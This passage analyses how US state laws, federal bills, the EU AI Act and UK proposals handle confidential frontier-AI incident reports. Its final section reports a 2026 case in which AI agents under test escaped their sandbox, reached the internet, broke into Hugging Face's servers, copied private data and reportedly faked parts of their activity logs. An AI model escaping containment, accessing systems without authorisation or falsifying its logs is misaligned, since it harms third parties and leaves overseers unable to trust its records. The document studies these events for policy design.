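An exemption also only lets an agency refuse a request. It doesn't generally stop the agency from publishing the record voluntarily, and an agency that gives an exempt record to one member of the public usually can't withhold it from others. California's general records law makes an exception to this rule when an agency shares the record with a government agency that agrees to keep it confidential. Only people authorised in writing by the head of the receiving agency may then obtain it. Cal OES should therefore get this agreement before it forwards a report, because SB 53 itself wouldn't bind the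 recipient.

Even that agreement might not stop the recipient from using the report against the developer. Cal OES would have to ask for a separate promise not to, and an enforcement agency might refuse.

### New York and Illinois

New York's law gives officials more freedom to share. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). On 10 November, the state opened a portal where large developers must register by 1 January, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026).

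The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the final text of the law, lets the office that administers it send both incident reports and internal-use summaries to "other governmental entities". That phrase has no geographical limit, so it could include California, the Commerce Department or, on its face, a foreign government. The office must consider sending reports to New York's Attorney General, who can seek penalties of up to $1 million from a large developer for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The office "may consider" the risks to trade secrets and security, but an official who ignored them would not break this rule.

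Illinois follows California more closely. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lets the Attorney General and the emergency management agency each forward incident reports after strongly considering the same risks. Both offices receive every incident report, so a developer that wants to keep a passage within the state has to persuade both not to forward it.

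| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| What officials may expressly forward | Incident and whistleblower reports | Incident reports and internal-use summaries | Incident reports |
| Who may receive it | Legislature, Governor, federal government, appropriate state agencies | Other governmental entities | Legislature, Governor, federal government, appropriate state agencies |
| Risks to secrecy and security | Officials must strongly consider them | Officials may consider them | Officials must strongly consider them |
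| Does the state's exemption cover the legislature's copy? | No | Yes | Yes |

The exemptions in New York and Illinois appear to contain drafting mistakes. New York exempts internal-use reports filed under section 1421, but the duty to file them is in section 1422. Illinois exempts whistleblower reports made under Section 30, but its whistleblower rules are in Section 20. A court would probably correct errors this obvious, and other exemptions might protect much of the material. Each legislature could remove the doubt by correcting the section number.

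All three states also let developers satisfy the state reporting duty by following a federal rule that the state has designated as equivalent. California might then receive no report. New York would still get one, because developers must send it a copy when they report to federal authorities. Illinois can designate only a federal law that also requires independent audits, so it could not designate H.R. 9477, which covers only reporting.

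### The same incident reported twice

H.R. 9477 would not preempt the state laws, so a developer might have to report the same theft of model weights to Commerce and to New York. The bill protects information "submitted under this section", which describes the report to Commerce but not the one to New York. If New York forwarded its report to the Federal Trade Commission, the commission could argue that it had obtained the facts independently of the federal report.

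The bill's wording favours the commission. The developer would answer that Congress can't have meant to withdraw protection from information just because a state also wanted it, which is a reasonable argument about the bill's purpose.

The result could be different if New York had accepted the federal rule as equivalent. The developer would then send New York a copy of its Commerce report, which would contain information submitted under the federal law, so the bill's use restriction would bind New York too. The state's Attorney General might therefore have more freedom to sue if the state required its own report.

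Congress could close this gap by protecting the same facts when a developer reports them to a state. But that would make it harder for states to enforce their own laws, and some members who oppose preemption might see it as indirect preemption.

### Narayan's proposal for a shared platform

States without a reporting law may learn very little about incidents at frontier developers. Narayan (2026) argues in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that states could securely share confidential reports through an existing platform for financial regulators.

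Narayan is concerned about models that only a developer's staff can use, which sometimes have fewer safeguards than public models. Most of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were copies of an unreleased research model. To test the agents' abilities, OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally block risky hacking.

New York's law might not require a developer to report a similar incident. Loss of control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, although some cases in which a model deceives its developer also count. The developer's regular summary of internal risks could still describe the incident. New York is a sensible place to start because it is the only one of the three states with an express power to forward those summaries.

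Narayan is right that New York doesn't need a new law to send reports. The office that holds them is part of the Department of Financial Services, which already works with financial regulators elsewhere, and the phrase "other governmental entities" is broad enough to include those regulators.

Keeping the reports confidential in the state that receives them is harder. New York exempts forwarded reports from its own records law, but it can't change another state's. California's exemption for incident reports covers those submitted to Cal OES under SB 53, so a report that New York had collected under a different law probably wouldn't qualify, and California would have to rely on its general exemptions. A confidentiality agreement between the two states would help, but an agency usually can't exempt itself from its public-records law by contract.

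A platform for sharing information may have its own legal protection. For example, state regulators use the Nationwide Multistate Licensing System to license mortgage lenders and other financial companies. A federal statute preserves the confidentiality of material in that system when officials who oversee mortgages or financial services share it, and overrides public-records laws for protected material. If the statute covered AI reports, it would solve much of the confidentiality problem.

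But Congress wrote the statute for financial regulation, so a court might doubt that it covers a report about an AI agent that escaped its developer's control. Even if it does, it protects sharing among financial regulators, and the officials who most need the report may work in an emergency office or public health department. A bank regulator who forwarded the report to them might lose the platform's protection. A reliable national system would therefore probably need new legislation, at least in some of the receiving states.

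A shared platform would be much safer than emailing reports to dozens of offices, because it could require strong logins, record who opened each file and end access for officials who change jobs. Those controls help less after someone downloads a report to an office computer. A state agency with poor security could then expose the report, even if New York had protected it well.

Financial regulators already hold sensitive information, but a detailed account of how a developer protects its model weights would interest foreign intelligence services as well as ordinary criminals. Giving all 50 states access to the full file would create many more opportunities to steal it, and few states have staff who could interpret it.

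New York could instead use the platform for short alerts covering what happened, which services are at risk and whom to call, and keep the full report in New York. Other states would have less information to judge the danger for themselves, but they could request more. The New York State Senate text lets the office make rules and mentions "sharing plans and protocols", so the office could probably do this without new legislation.

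### The FRONTIER Act's opt-in for state attorneys general

Under the U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act, the federal government would share incident reports and internal-use summaries with any state attorney general who opts in. A second opt-in would cover reports from the licensed assessors of very large developers, and referrals in which an assessor asks for enforcement.

The bill is unclear about which version of an assessor's report the states would receive. The opt-in clause refers to the reports themselves, which suggests the full text. Another clause requires developers to send a redacted copy to attorneys general who have opted in, and only the Under Secretary and the US Attorney General have an express right to see the unredacted one. A state official who thinks a redaction is too broad may ask the Under Secretary to review it within 30 days. The drafters probably intended states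 to receive the redacted version, but they should make this explicit in the bill.

A state attorney general who opted in could sue a developer for violating the reporting and transparency rules. The state would normally have to send the complaint first to the US Attorney General, who could join the case. If the US Attorney General later brought a separate case over the same violation, the state's case would pause. A clause in the bill is also meant to stop a state from suing while a federal case is under way, but for these violations it refers to the wrong subparagraph. Nothing expressly prevents two states from suing over the same violation, although a court might allow only one penalty.

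States could also use the reports under their own laws, because the bill preserves generally applicable laws that do not target AI developers. For example, a state could use a report it received through the opt-in to support an ordinary consumer-protection case against a developer whose advertised safeguard did not work.

The bill also does not exempt the states' copies from state public-records laws. Many of those laws protect investigation files, but an attorney general may receive a report without opening an investigation. The Under Secretary's regulations could require an attorney general to show, before opting in, that state law would keep the reports confidential. This would be easier to defend than a regulation overriding state records laws, because the bill gives the Under Secretary no clear power to override them.

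### What preemption would do to state reporting

The FRONTIER Act would bar states from adopting or enforcing any requirement that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in certain areas, including reporting safety or security incidents to a state. The scope of this ban depends heavily on the word "new", which the bill doesn't define.

On one reading, "new" means later than the federal act. If Congress passed the bill in 2027, the reporting duties already in force in California, New York and Illinois would survive, but the states could not add to them. For example, New York's office has the power to require more information after an incident, and a rule that used this power would probably be a new obligation.

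Developers would prefer to read "new" as covering any duty that the state's AI law created, whenever the state enacted it. They could argue that the clause forbids states to "enforce" such requirements as well as adopt them, and that Congress would gain little uniformity if three different reporting systems survived. The first reading is closer to the ordinary meaning of "new", and it still gives "enforce" a purpose, because it would bar states from enforcing laws they adopted after the federal one. Courts would almost certainly have to decide between the readings unless Congress named a cutoff date.

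If the developers won, state emergency offices would lose the most. The opt-in covers attorneys general but not emergency offices, so Cal OES would no longer have a right to receive incident reports from developers or Commerce. It would depend on California's Attorney General to pass them on, which the bill neither authorises nor forbids. The bill's separate duty to report emergencies to law enforcement would remain.

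Preemption would probably not affect reports that the states already held, because the clause concerns obligations on developers, and Cal OES would impose none by forwarding an old report.

### Notices to Congress

Congress can't oversee a confidential reporting system if it never learns what the reports contain. H.R. 9477 provides for notices to congressional leaders and committee chairs. The FRONTIER Act would give Congress anonymised yearly statistics on ordinary incidents, but it would require much more detail when the Secretary of Commerce suspends or restricts a model in an emergency.

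Within three days of such an order, the Secretary would have to send a copy, the reasons for the order and any technical assessment to the Senate commerce committee, the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the judiciary committees of both houses. The public would see only final orders, and the Secretary could redact trade secrets and security details from them. The bill does not provide for redacting the committees' copies, although material that met the requirements for classification could go in a classified annex.

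Confidential information has weaker protection once it reaches Congress. H.R. 9477 extends its use restrictions to other agencies that receive the information, but Congress is not an agency. A committee chair who learned of a failed safeguard could question the developer's chief executive about it at a televised hearing. Some protection from public disclosure remains. A journalist can't use FOIA to demand a committee's copy, because FOIA doesn't apply to Congress. In *Murphy v. Department of the Army* (1979), a federal appeals court held that the Army could still withhold a document from the public after giving it to a member of Congress.

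The Constitution also protects members of Congress from prosecution or lawsuits over what they say in legislative proceedings. In 1971, Senator Mike Gravel read from the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee meeting and placed them in the public record. The Supreme Court held in *Gravel v. United States* (1972) that he could not be prosecuted for this, but that the protection did not cover arranging for a private company to publish the papers. A member who read a developer's incident report aloud at a hearing would have the same protection. The House or Senate could discipline the member, but that would not make the information secret again.

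This is a reason to limit what the notices contain, but a poor reason to keep Congress uninformed. A notice could name the developer, describe the danger and say what Commerce had done, without explaining how to repeat an attack. Members who needed the technical details could read them at a secure office. They would have less time to study the material and would need help from technically trained staff, but Commerce would have fewer copies to track.

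### Article 78 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's main confidentiality rules for AI regulators are in Article 78 of its AI Act. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them, and Article 78 covers what they submit. The article has applied since August 2025.

Article 78 of the EU AI Act binds the Commission, national regulators and anyone else involved in applying the Act. An outside expert who tests a model for the AI Office therefore has a duty of confidentiality, whereas the US Trade Secrets Act doesn't cover ordinary contractors. Authorities may request only data that is strictly necessary for assessing risk and exercising their powers. They must protect the data with adequate cybersecurity and delete it once they no longer need it for the purpose they obtained it for. None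 of the three US state laws has a comparable deletion rule.

Authorities may still exchange information and issue warnings. The strictest rules on exchange protect police, border, immigration and asylum authorities that use certain high-risk AI systems. If disclosing confidentially exchanged information about such a system would endanger public and national security, an authority must first consult the national authority that supplied the information and the body using the system. Authorities may not exchange sensitive operational data. If one of these bodies developed the system itself, the technical documents stay on its premises, and only regulatory staff with the right security clearance may see them.

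A frontier developer gets less protection under these rules than a police force. Article 78 gives the developer no general right to be consulted before the AI Office shares the developer's incident report with a national regulator. It also doesn't stop the Commission from using the report in a case against the developer, where the fine can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The deletion rule limits how long officials can keep the data, but they may keep it while they need it to enforce the Act.

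The Commission's general law on public access to documents adds some uncertainty. It lets the Commission withhold documents whose release would harm a company's commercial interests, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. FOIA's Exemption 4 has no such test. A campaign group could therefore argue in Europe that people need to know about a dangerous fault even if publication would hurt the developer.

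Article 78 also lets the Commission and EU countries exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU where necessary, if they have an arrangement with those regulators that guarantees adequate confidentiality. In the United States, H.R. 9477's sharing clause covers only federal agencies, and the FRONTIER Act has no clause on foreign governments. An American official who wanted to send a trade secret to the EU or the UK would need legal authority from another source or the developer's consent.

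### The UK committee's proposals

The United Kingdom has no law that specifically requires frontier developers to report incidents or let the government test their models. Its AI Security Institute relies on voluntary cooperation. In November 2026, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* identified ten gaps in this system and recommended ways to close them. The gaps include the lack of statutory powers for model access and of mandatory incident reporting.

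The committee praised the institute's work but pointed out that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee that officials will see a model before release, that they will hear about an incident, or that anyone will act if the institute and the company disagree about whether a model is safe. The committee also wanted powers to restrict or halt a model's deployment, and a legal duty on developers to prevent harm.

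These powers would change the risk developers take by being candid. The institute is not a regulator, so a company that shows it a weakness today is not reporting to the body that would punish it. If Parliament made reporting compulsory and gave ministers power to stop a model, drafters would have to decide whether the institute could pass its test results to those ministers, the police or the intelligence services. They would also have to consider the Freedom of Information Act 2000, which protects information the government received in confidence but applies a public-interest test to its separate exemption for commercial interests.

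British law would also be difficult to enforce abroad. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee noted that companies in the United States and China, outside the UK's jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models. The committee is collecting evidence on how the UK could help secure a global convention on AI safety in 2027, when it chairs the G20 group of major economies.

A convention could set rules for how governments treat the reports they share with one another. An American developer might report an incident to both the British and American governments, and British officials might later send their copy to an American regulator. H.R. 9477 would probably not protect that copy, for the same reason that it would not protect a separate report to New York. Governments could agree that a shared report keeps the use restrictions of the country that first received it. This would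 not help much if that country had no restrictions, so they would also need to agree on minimum protections.

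## Keeping a submission secure and checking how it is used

Agreements about who may read a report don't protect it from theft. Each office that keeps a copy has its own computers, passwords and staff, and a thief only has to get past the weakest. If each office had a 2% chance of a breach each year, and the breaches were unrelated, a report held by ten offices would have about an 18% chance of being stolen in a given year.

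A file on several developers' weaknesses is more valuable than any single report in it. Without the file, a spy who wanted to know how to defeat five companies' safeguards would have to break into all five. The file would also show which company monitored its systems least and which tricks worked on every model. Stronger oversight could make the file larger. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) outlines a regime in which high-risk developers would send the government security plans, incident reports and quarterly risk reports, and the government would test their defences by trying to break in. Such a regime could make developers much harder to steal from, but anyone who stole the government's records would learn how to get past those defences.

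### The 2024 intrusion at CISA

In January 2024, a hacker got into a remote-access device on CISA's Chemical Security Assessment Tool. According to CISA's *Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT) Ivanti Notification*, the system held surveys of each facility's dangerous chemicals, assessments of its weaknesses, and security plans describing its alarms, barriers and cyber defences. It also held personal details of people whom facilities had submitted to be checked for terrorist ties. There were 506,191 of these people, according to a notice to Congress attached to a letter from Senate Judiciary Committee chair Grassley (2025).

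The software company Ivanti made the device. On 19 January, four days before the intrusion began, CISA had ordered federal agencies to deal with flaws in the same Ivanti products. CISA later said it had quickly followed its own order. The hacker installed a web shell, a hidden program that accepts commands over the internet, and used it several times over two days. After a security researcher and a vendor alerted CISA, the agency took the system offline, cut it off from the rest of the network and began an investigation.

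The data was encrypted, and CISA found no evidence that the hacker had taken any data or gone beyond the Ivanti device. However, according to the notice to Congress, the system was antiquated and investigators had limited visibility into it, so CISA "cannot disprove access or exfiltration with a high degree of confidence". Investigators also found copies of the encryption keys in the same environment, although CISA believed the hacker could not have seen them. By late April, CISA had not identified the hacker.

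CISA was slow to tell the people affected. The Record reported the intrusion in March, but CISA would not name the systems involved at the time. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), CISA's parent department, notified Congress on 29 March, nine weeks after the discovery. CISA wrote to the chemical facilities on 20 June, nearly five months after the discovery (CISA, 2024). A developer whose stolen report described an unfixed flaw would need to know about the theft within hours.

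### Safeguards and their costs

The simplest protection is to collect less. A developer reporting a jailbreak could explain which safeguard failed and how often the method worked, but leave out the prompt. Officials who needed the prompt would have to ask for it, which could delay them by a day in an emergency, and until then they would have to trust the developer's account. Collecting less can also leave an agency unable to warn people directly. CISA had no authority to collect contact details for the people in its chemical facility files, so it had to ask the facilities to warn them.

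Officials can also read sensitive material at the developer's premises instead of taking a copy. Under the U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act, a developer may require the auditor in a yearly compliance audit to work on site, and may restrict note-taking and copying. The auditor loses some independence, because the developer controls the room and may be able to see which files the auditor opens. Without a copy, it may also be hard to prove later what a document contained.

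A digital fingerprint can help an auditor detect changes to a document without taking a copy. The auditor runs the document through a hash function, which produces a short code that would almost certainly be different if anyone changed even one character, and takes away only the code. If the developer later produces an altered version, its code won't match. A fingerprint can't restore a deleted file, so the developer should also be required to keep the original.

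The FRONTIER Act would require the licensed assessors of very large developers to keep each unredacted report and its supporting materials for at least five years. A private firm that assessed several rivals would then hold a record of their weaknesses much like the one that makes a government file attractive to spies. Congress could let assessors leave the supporting materials with the developer and keep only the fingerprints.

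The information that still has to reach the agency needs a secure route. A portal should check the sender's identity, encrypt the report and quickly move it to a system that outsiders cannot reach from the internet. Checking identity takes time, so a developer should set up its account before it has anything to report. Members of the public who report incidents under the FRONTIER Act should have a separate portal, because that portal would have to accept files from strangers.

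Agencies should store the most dangerous details, such as a working jailbreak or the results of a pathogen test, separately from the main report and keep the encryption keys somewhere else. The main report can refer to these details by number. Separating the details slows people down. For example, an analyst on night duty might have the report but not the prompt needed to check whether an attack still works. EPA's *TSCA CBI Training*, which deals with confidential business information about chemicals, covers a virtual desktop that staff may use only in private spaces they can control.

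Named access means the agency lists the individuals who may open a file, instead of giving access to a whole office. Someone has to update the list when people change jobs, and a short list may leave nobody available to open the file on a holiday weekend.

Access logs record who opened, printed or copied each file, and detailed logs might have helped CISA work out what the hacker had seen. Someone outside the team that handles the files should review the logs, because the person misusing a file may be the team's manager. The review takes staff time, and it means one more person knows which developers have had incidents.

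Setting deletion dates for records limits how much a thief can find. CISA stopped collecting personal details for the chemical programme in July 2023, but records going back to December 2015 were still at risk when the hacker broke in six months later. An agency could delete the technical details of a flaw a year after the developer fixed it and keep a summary. Doing so would lose material that might reveal a slow trend, and possibly evidence of a crime. Federal agencies need the National Archives to approve their deletion schedules, so Commerce would have to plan ahead.

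### What the bills leave to later rules

The bills settle very few of these details. H.R. 9477 and the FRONTIER Act leave most of them to the Commerce Department, and Senator Warner's bill leaves the security of model weights to the NSA.

| Safeguard | H.R. 9477 | FRONTIER Act | Warner bill, for models given to the NSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure submission | Commerce must set up secure mechanisms | Confidential channel for incident and risk reports; secure method for assessors' reports | "Secure environment" for testing |
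| Limits on who may look | Left to Commerce's procedures | Need to know, for incident and risk reports | Terms of use for outside researchers |
| Access logs | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Deletion by the government | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Telling the developer about a breach | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Specific penalty for an official's misuse | None | None | None |

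H.R. 9477 doesn't specify what Commerce's procedures against unauthorised disclosure must contain. Leaving details to regulations is reasonable, because security methods change faster than statutes, but Congress could still require logs, deletion dates and prompt notice of a breach without prescribing any technology.

The U.S. Senate text of Warner's bill would require the NSA to write rules, including audit requirements, for how AI companies handle and store any intelligence it shares with them under a proposed pilot programme. The companies could use the intelligence only to counter malicious foreign activity against the supply chains of AI models that the government buys. The bill has no similar rules for the model weights that companies would have to give the NSA.

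General federal law fills some of the gaps. Agencies must follow information-security standards and tell Congress about a major incident within seven days of deciding that it is major. DHS took two months to decide this about the incident involving the chemical system, and it based the decision on how many people and organisations had data at risk. A file on AI weaknesses might name hardly anyone, so its theft would count as major only if officials judged it likely to harm national security or another listed interest.

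### The Protected Critical Infrastructure Information programme

The federal government's Protected Critical Infrastructure Information (PCII) programme already has many of the safeguards that the AI bills lack. Since 2002, it has let companies volunteer information about the security of power grids, water systems and other essential services. Section 673 of title 6 of the U.S. Code (2024) sets out its main protections.

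Suppose a developer finds that its model can disable a pump controller that many water utilities use, and decides to warn CISA. To get protection under the Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002, the developer must mark the document with a statement that it is submitting the information voluntarily and expects the Act's protection. If the developer phones CISA first, it can send the statement within a reasonable time of the call. DHS's archived page *Using & Disseminating PCII* warns that unmarked copies are not protected, so the developer should not assume that the law covers a copy it sends elsewhere.

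Only authorised users may read the information. According to CISA's *PCII Program Frequently Asked Questions*, they must have homeland security duties, complete training every year and need the particular information. State and local staff must also sign a non-disclosure agreement. Before sharing a document, an official should look up the recipient in a database of users (CISA, *Sharing PCII*, 2024). In an emergency, someone without training can become a temporary user by reading the cover sheet and agreeing to follow the rules and take the training within 30 days. This is a sensible compromise that Commerce could copy.

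The programme also limits what officials may do with the information:

- Federal officials may use it only for the programme's purposes, such as analysis and warnings, unless the company consents in writing. There are exceptions for criminal investigations, Congress and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.
- State and local governments may use it only to protect infrastructure or to investigate and prosecute crimes, and need the company's written consent to pass it on.
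- No government or private party may use it "directly" in a civil lawsuit without the company's consent, if the company submitted it in good faith.

These limits are stricter than H.R. 9477's in that they cover uses against anyone, not just the company that submitted the information. But they are weaker in other ways, because prosecutors can use the information against that company, and the word "directly" may allow a civil investigator to follow a lead from it.

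A federal employee who knowingly discloses the information without authority faces a fine, up to a year in prison, or both, and must lose their job. Like the penalty in the Trade Secrets Act, this one does not cover improper use.

Most AI submissions would not qualify for the programme. It covers only information that a company voluntarily gives DHS about the security of critical infrastructure, so it would not protect a report that H.R. 9477 required a developer to send to Commerce. An incident report that a developer volunteers to CISA under the October 2026 practices might qualify if the incident threatens a power grid or a hospital, but probably not if it involves only a model deceiving its testers.

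Training and marking also don't stop hackers. CISA's *PCII Management System* (2021) states that the programme's database was then inside the security architecture of a larger system, the CISA Gateway. The January 2024 attack compromised the Gateway as well as the chemical system. CISA told Grassley that it had seen no sign of anyone improperly viewing or taking records from either system, but the published letters don't show whether the hacker reached the PCII database.

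### Officials and evaluators with ties to AI companies

Officials who read developers' reports learn things that a competitor would pay for. Federal ethics law bars officials from working on matters that affect a company they are negotiating a job with. It also permanently bars former officials from representing a new employer before the government on a specific case or contract that they worked on personally and substantially as officials. But they can usually advise the employer behind the scenes, and the law doesn't generally stop them from joining a competitor of a company whose reports they read.

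The criminal penalties may not cover former officials either. The Trade Secrets Act and the PCII penalty both apply to a person who makes a disclosure while "being an officer or employee of the United States". Read literally, neither covers someone who describes a developer's training methods a month after leaving government. The developer could sue the former official and the new employer under ordinary trade-secret law, but it would have to find out what the official had told the employer.

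None of the three bills adds a rule on officials' later jobs. An agency could end an official's access on the day the official starts talks about another job, and require a secrecy agreement that continues after the official leaves. It could also ask officials to wait a year before working on the same subject for a competitor of the developer that submitted the information. The wait would be the most effective of these measures, but it would also make hiring the hardest, because few people can evaluate a frontier model and many would refuse a government job that kept them out of industry for a year.

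Outside evaluators raise a similar problem. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could not hire a compliance auditor if either had a financial interest in the other. But the bill doesn't expressly stop an auditor from owning shares in the developer's main competitor. The auditor would have to describe its conflicts of interest in its report, but by then it would already have seen the developer's files. Congress could fix this by extending the ban to cover financial interests between an auditor and any frontier developer.

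The bill is stricter about licensed assessors, who must show that they are independent of the AI industry as a whole. Commerce would have to write rules on their conflicts of interest and funding, and could revoke a licence. According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), GAO would report every year on whether the assessors were independent in practice. Developers would still pay the assessors' fees, and many qualified staff would be former employees or shareholders of a developer. Banning all of them could leave too few assessors.

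Warner's bill would create a board that includes experts from AI companies. These experts would have to disclose their financial ties publicly and stay out of discussions and votes from which they or their employers would directly and materially benefit. The bill doesn't expressly stop them from receiving the papers for those meetings, so the board's policy should.

### Finding and punishing misuse

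If an official misuses a report, a colleague or someone reviewing the access logs may notice and tell the department's inspector general, an internal watchdog with some independence. An inspector general can demand the department's records, recommend discipline and refer crimes to prosecutors, but cannot order compensation for the developer.

The PCII programme has a more detailed process. The current regulation, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, requires programme managers to notify the DHS inspector general before they investigate a suspected violation, and to report evidence of wrongdoing to the Justice Department's Criminal Division. An archived DHS page also lists self-inspections, annual reports, site visits and system audits. These checks can find careless handling before it causes harm, but to carry them out, a small AI office would have to take staff away from reading incident reports.

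Congress would learn little about misuse of submissions from the reports that the two House bills require. H.R. 9477's notices and the FRONTIER Act's yearly statistics would cover incidents at developers, not mistakes at Commerce, and GAO's reports would cover the assessors. Congress could amend either bill to require Commerce to report how many people opened submissions, how many copies it sent elsewhere and how many breaches or violations it found.

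Prosecutors would have trouble convicting an official who was allowed to open a file but did so for a bad reason. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police sergeant searched a licence-plate database in return for money. The Supreme Court held that this did not violate the federal computer-hacking law, because the sergeant was entitled to use the database. The Trade Secrets Act might apply if an official passed the information to someone else, and bribery laws might apply if the official took money. An official who only used the information to choose a supplier might commit no crime.

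A lawsuit is more promising after a leak. In *Jerome Stevens Pharmaceuticals v. FDA* (2005), a federal appeals court let a drug company pursue a claim for damages after the Food and Drug Administration allegedly put the company's trade secrets on a public website. But the statute behind the PCII programme does not itself let companies sue to enforce it, and H.R. 9477 does not expressly create a right to sue either.

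The drug company could discover the leak because the website was public, but misuse inside the government may leave nothing for a developer to find. Suppose a Commerce analyst who is authorized to read a developer's report learns that the developer nearly lost its model weights. At lunch, the analyst mentions this to a friend who buys software for another department, and the friend chooses a different supplier. The access log shows only the analyst's legitimate visit, nobody has sent a document, and the developer receives an ordinary rejection letter.

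Investigators can also hide where a case began. In 2013, Reuters reported that a unit of the Drug Enforcement Administration had told agents to conceal the tips it gave them by recreating the trail of the investigation from other evidence. If an agency did this with an AI incident report, the developer would not know to argue that the evidence came from a protected source. If the report were misused in an intelligence operation, classification could hide the misuse even more completely.

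The PCII rules require companies to be notified of some kinds of misuse, but not all. The original 2004 regulation, reproduced by Chan Robles, required managers to tell a company in writing if its information was lost or disclosed without authorisation, unless doing so could harm the investigation. The current regulation also has a section on notifying the company. If an agency that already had the information used it in a forbidden way, that might not count as a loss or a disclosure.

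Tax law is a better model. A federal employee who deliberately looks at someone's tax return without authority commits a crime, even if the employee tells no one about it. The taxpayer can sue the government for at least $1,000 for each unlawful inspection or disclosure, and the Treasury must notify the taxpayer if prosecutors charge the employee. A $1,000 payment would matter little to a frontier developer, but it would benefit greatly from a rule requiring the government to tell it about any confirmed misuse of its report.

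## Tracing one incident through the rules

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No human directed the attack, and the public accounts describe no injuries. Both facts make it hard to apply laws written mostly for human hackers and disasters.

### What happened

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software that the test assigns to it. OpenAI intended them to work without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the technical report that OpenAI released with it on 26 August give these dates:

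- **Late May:** During training runs, agents found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet despite OpenAI's restrictions. An internal team noticed some of this.
- **27 June:** An alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were misusing an internal service. The on-call responders advised that the run did not need to stop.
- **5 July:** Staff found that agents had gained administrator-level control of the service, and took it offline. Testing resumed two days later.
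- **8 July:** Agents got back onto the internet.
- **11–13 July:** Agents broke into Hugging Face, ran code on dozens of its servers and copied some private data.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face announced the breach.
- **19–20 July:** A new alert led OpenAI to investigate. It connected its agents to the breach on 20 July and told Hugging Face.
- **21 July:** OpenAI disclosed its role publicly.

The agents were trying to find answers to the test. About 700 of them joined the attack, according to the news site Mission Local. Most of the activity came from the unreleased research model, but some agents ran on a version of the commercial model GPT-5.6 Sol that lacked the safeguards in customers' versions.

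These events happened, but only California's reporting law was in force at the time. The analysis of H.R. 9477, the FRONTIER Act and New York's law is therefore hypothetical. It assumes that all three had been in force since the spring and that each covered OpenAI and both models.

### Whether the incident was reportable

**H.R. 9477.** The bill would require a report when a model tries to circumvent safeguards or gain unauthorised access to systems. The agents did both. But the U.S. House of Representatives text excludes some behaviour that appears in tests, and OpenAI could rely on the exclusion only if it met all three of these conditions:

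- **The behaviour arose "solely through an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior".** ExploitGym invites models to attack assigned software, so OpenAI could argue that hacking was the point of the test. But the test did not invite them to escape from it or attack another company. Agents had also evaded restrictions in May during ordinary training. One of them, which had a spreadsheet to complete and could not open the linked files, tried to break through to the internet.
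- **The model was not in production deployment.** The research model was not. GPT-5.6 Sol was, at least by the time of the attack, although the particular copies in the test were not serving customers. The bill does not specify whether "the model" means the product or the copy.
- **The behaviour did not indicate how the model would act in deployment.** OpenAI argues that its production safeguards would have detected the attack. That shows OpenAI might have stopped a deployed model, but not that the model wouldn't have tried.

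OpenAI probably fails the first condition, which alone would rule out the exclusion. Whether it meets the third may depend on facts that change during an investigation. In an early statement quoted by KQED, OpenAI called the stronger model "pre-release", which suggests that customers would eventually get it. The August report described it as a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

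Even if the exclusion applied, OpenAI would probably have to report the models' abilities. A separate paragraph of the bill covers capabilities that could seriously help attacks on important software or widely used digital infrastructure, and it has no exclusion for tests. The agents found and used previously unknown flaws at two companies. The exclusion is therefore much less useful to developers than it first appears, because a hacking test that goes badly wrong usually reveals that the model has strong hacking abilities.

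The near-miss paragraph adds little here because the break-in succeeded. It would have mattered if Hugging Face had happened to shut down its servers for maintenance an hour before the agents tried to break in.

The **FRONTIER Act** would require a report of any "loss of control" of a frontier model, even if no one is killed or injured, but it does not define the phrase. In ordinary English, a developer has lost control of agents that leave their test environment and spend days inside another company's network without the developer's knowledge. OpenAI could answer that a developer loses control only when it tries to stop a model and can't. It could add that it never lost the ability to stop its agents, and that it began shutting down the test runs as soon as it understood the July alert.

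The broader reading is better because the U.S. House of Representatives text requires each incident report to state whether the incident involved internal use of a model, so the drafters clearly expected some reports about unreleased systems. The bill's preemption section also refers to loss of control over a "deployed" model, while the reporting definition omits "deployed". Still, a developer shouldn't have to infer its duties from another section. Congress could define loss of control as a model acting outside the limits its developer set, where the developer did not promptly detect the behavior or could not promptly stop it. Including "promptly" would mean that developers don't have to report every brief software error to the federal government.

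**California.** Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, Mission Local reported. A spokesperson later said the law was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

That is right for most of the definition. Loss of control counts in California only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nothing suggests that the attack caused the kind of harm that SB 53 calls catastrophic. The doubtful part requires no injury. It applies when, outside a test designed to elicit deception, a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. In late August, the research group METR reported that agents had faked parts of their activity logs. ExploitGym tests hacking, not deception, so OpenAI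 could not easily treat those false logs as part of the exercise.

It is harder to decide whether the deception showed an increased risk of catastrophe. The agents were looking for test answers, but similar behaviour in a power company's network could be disastrous. Snow spoke 16 days before METR published its findings, so Cal OES may have had less evidence when it formed its view. A court could reasonably disagree with Cal OES, but a developer that relied on its public position would have a good excuse for not filing.

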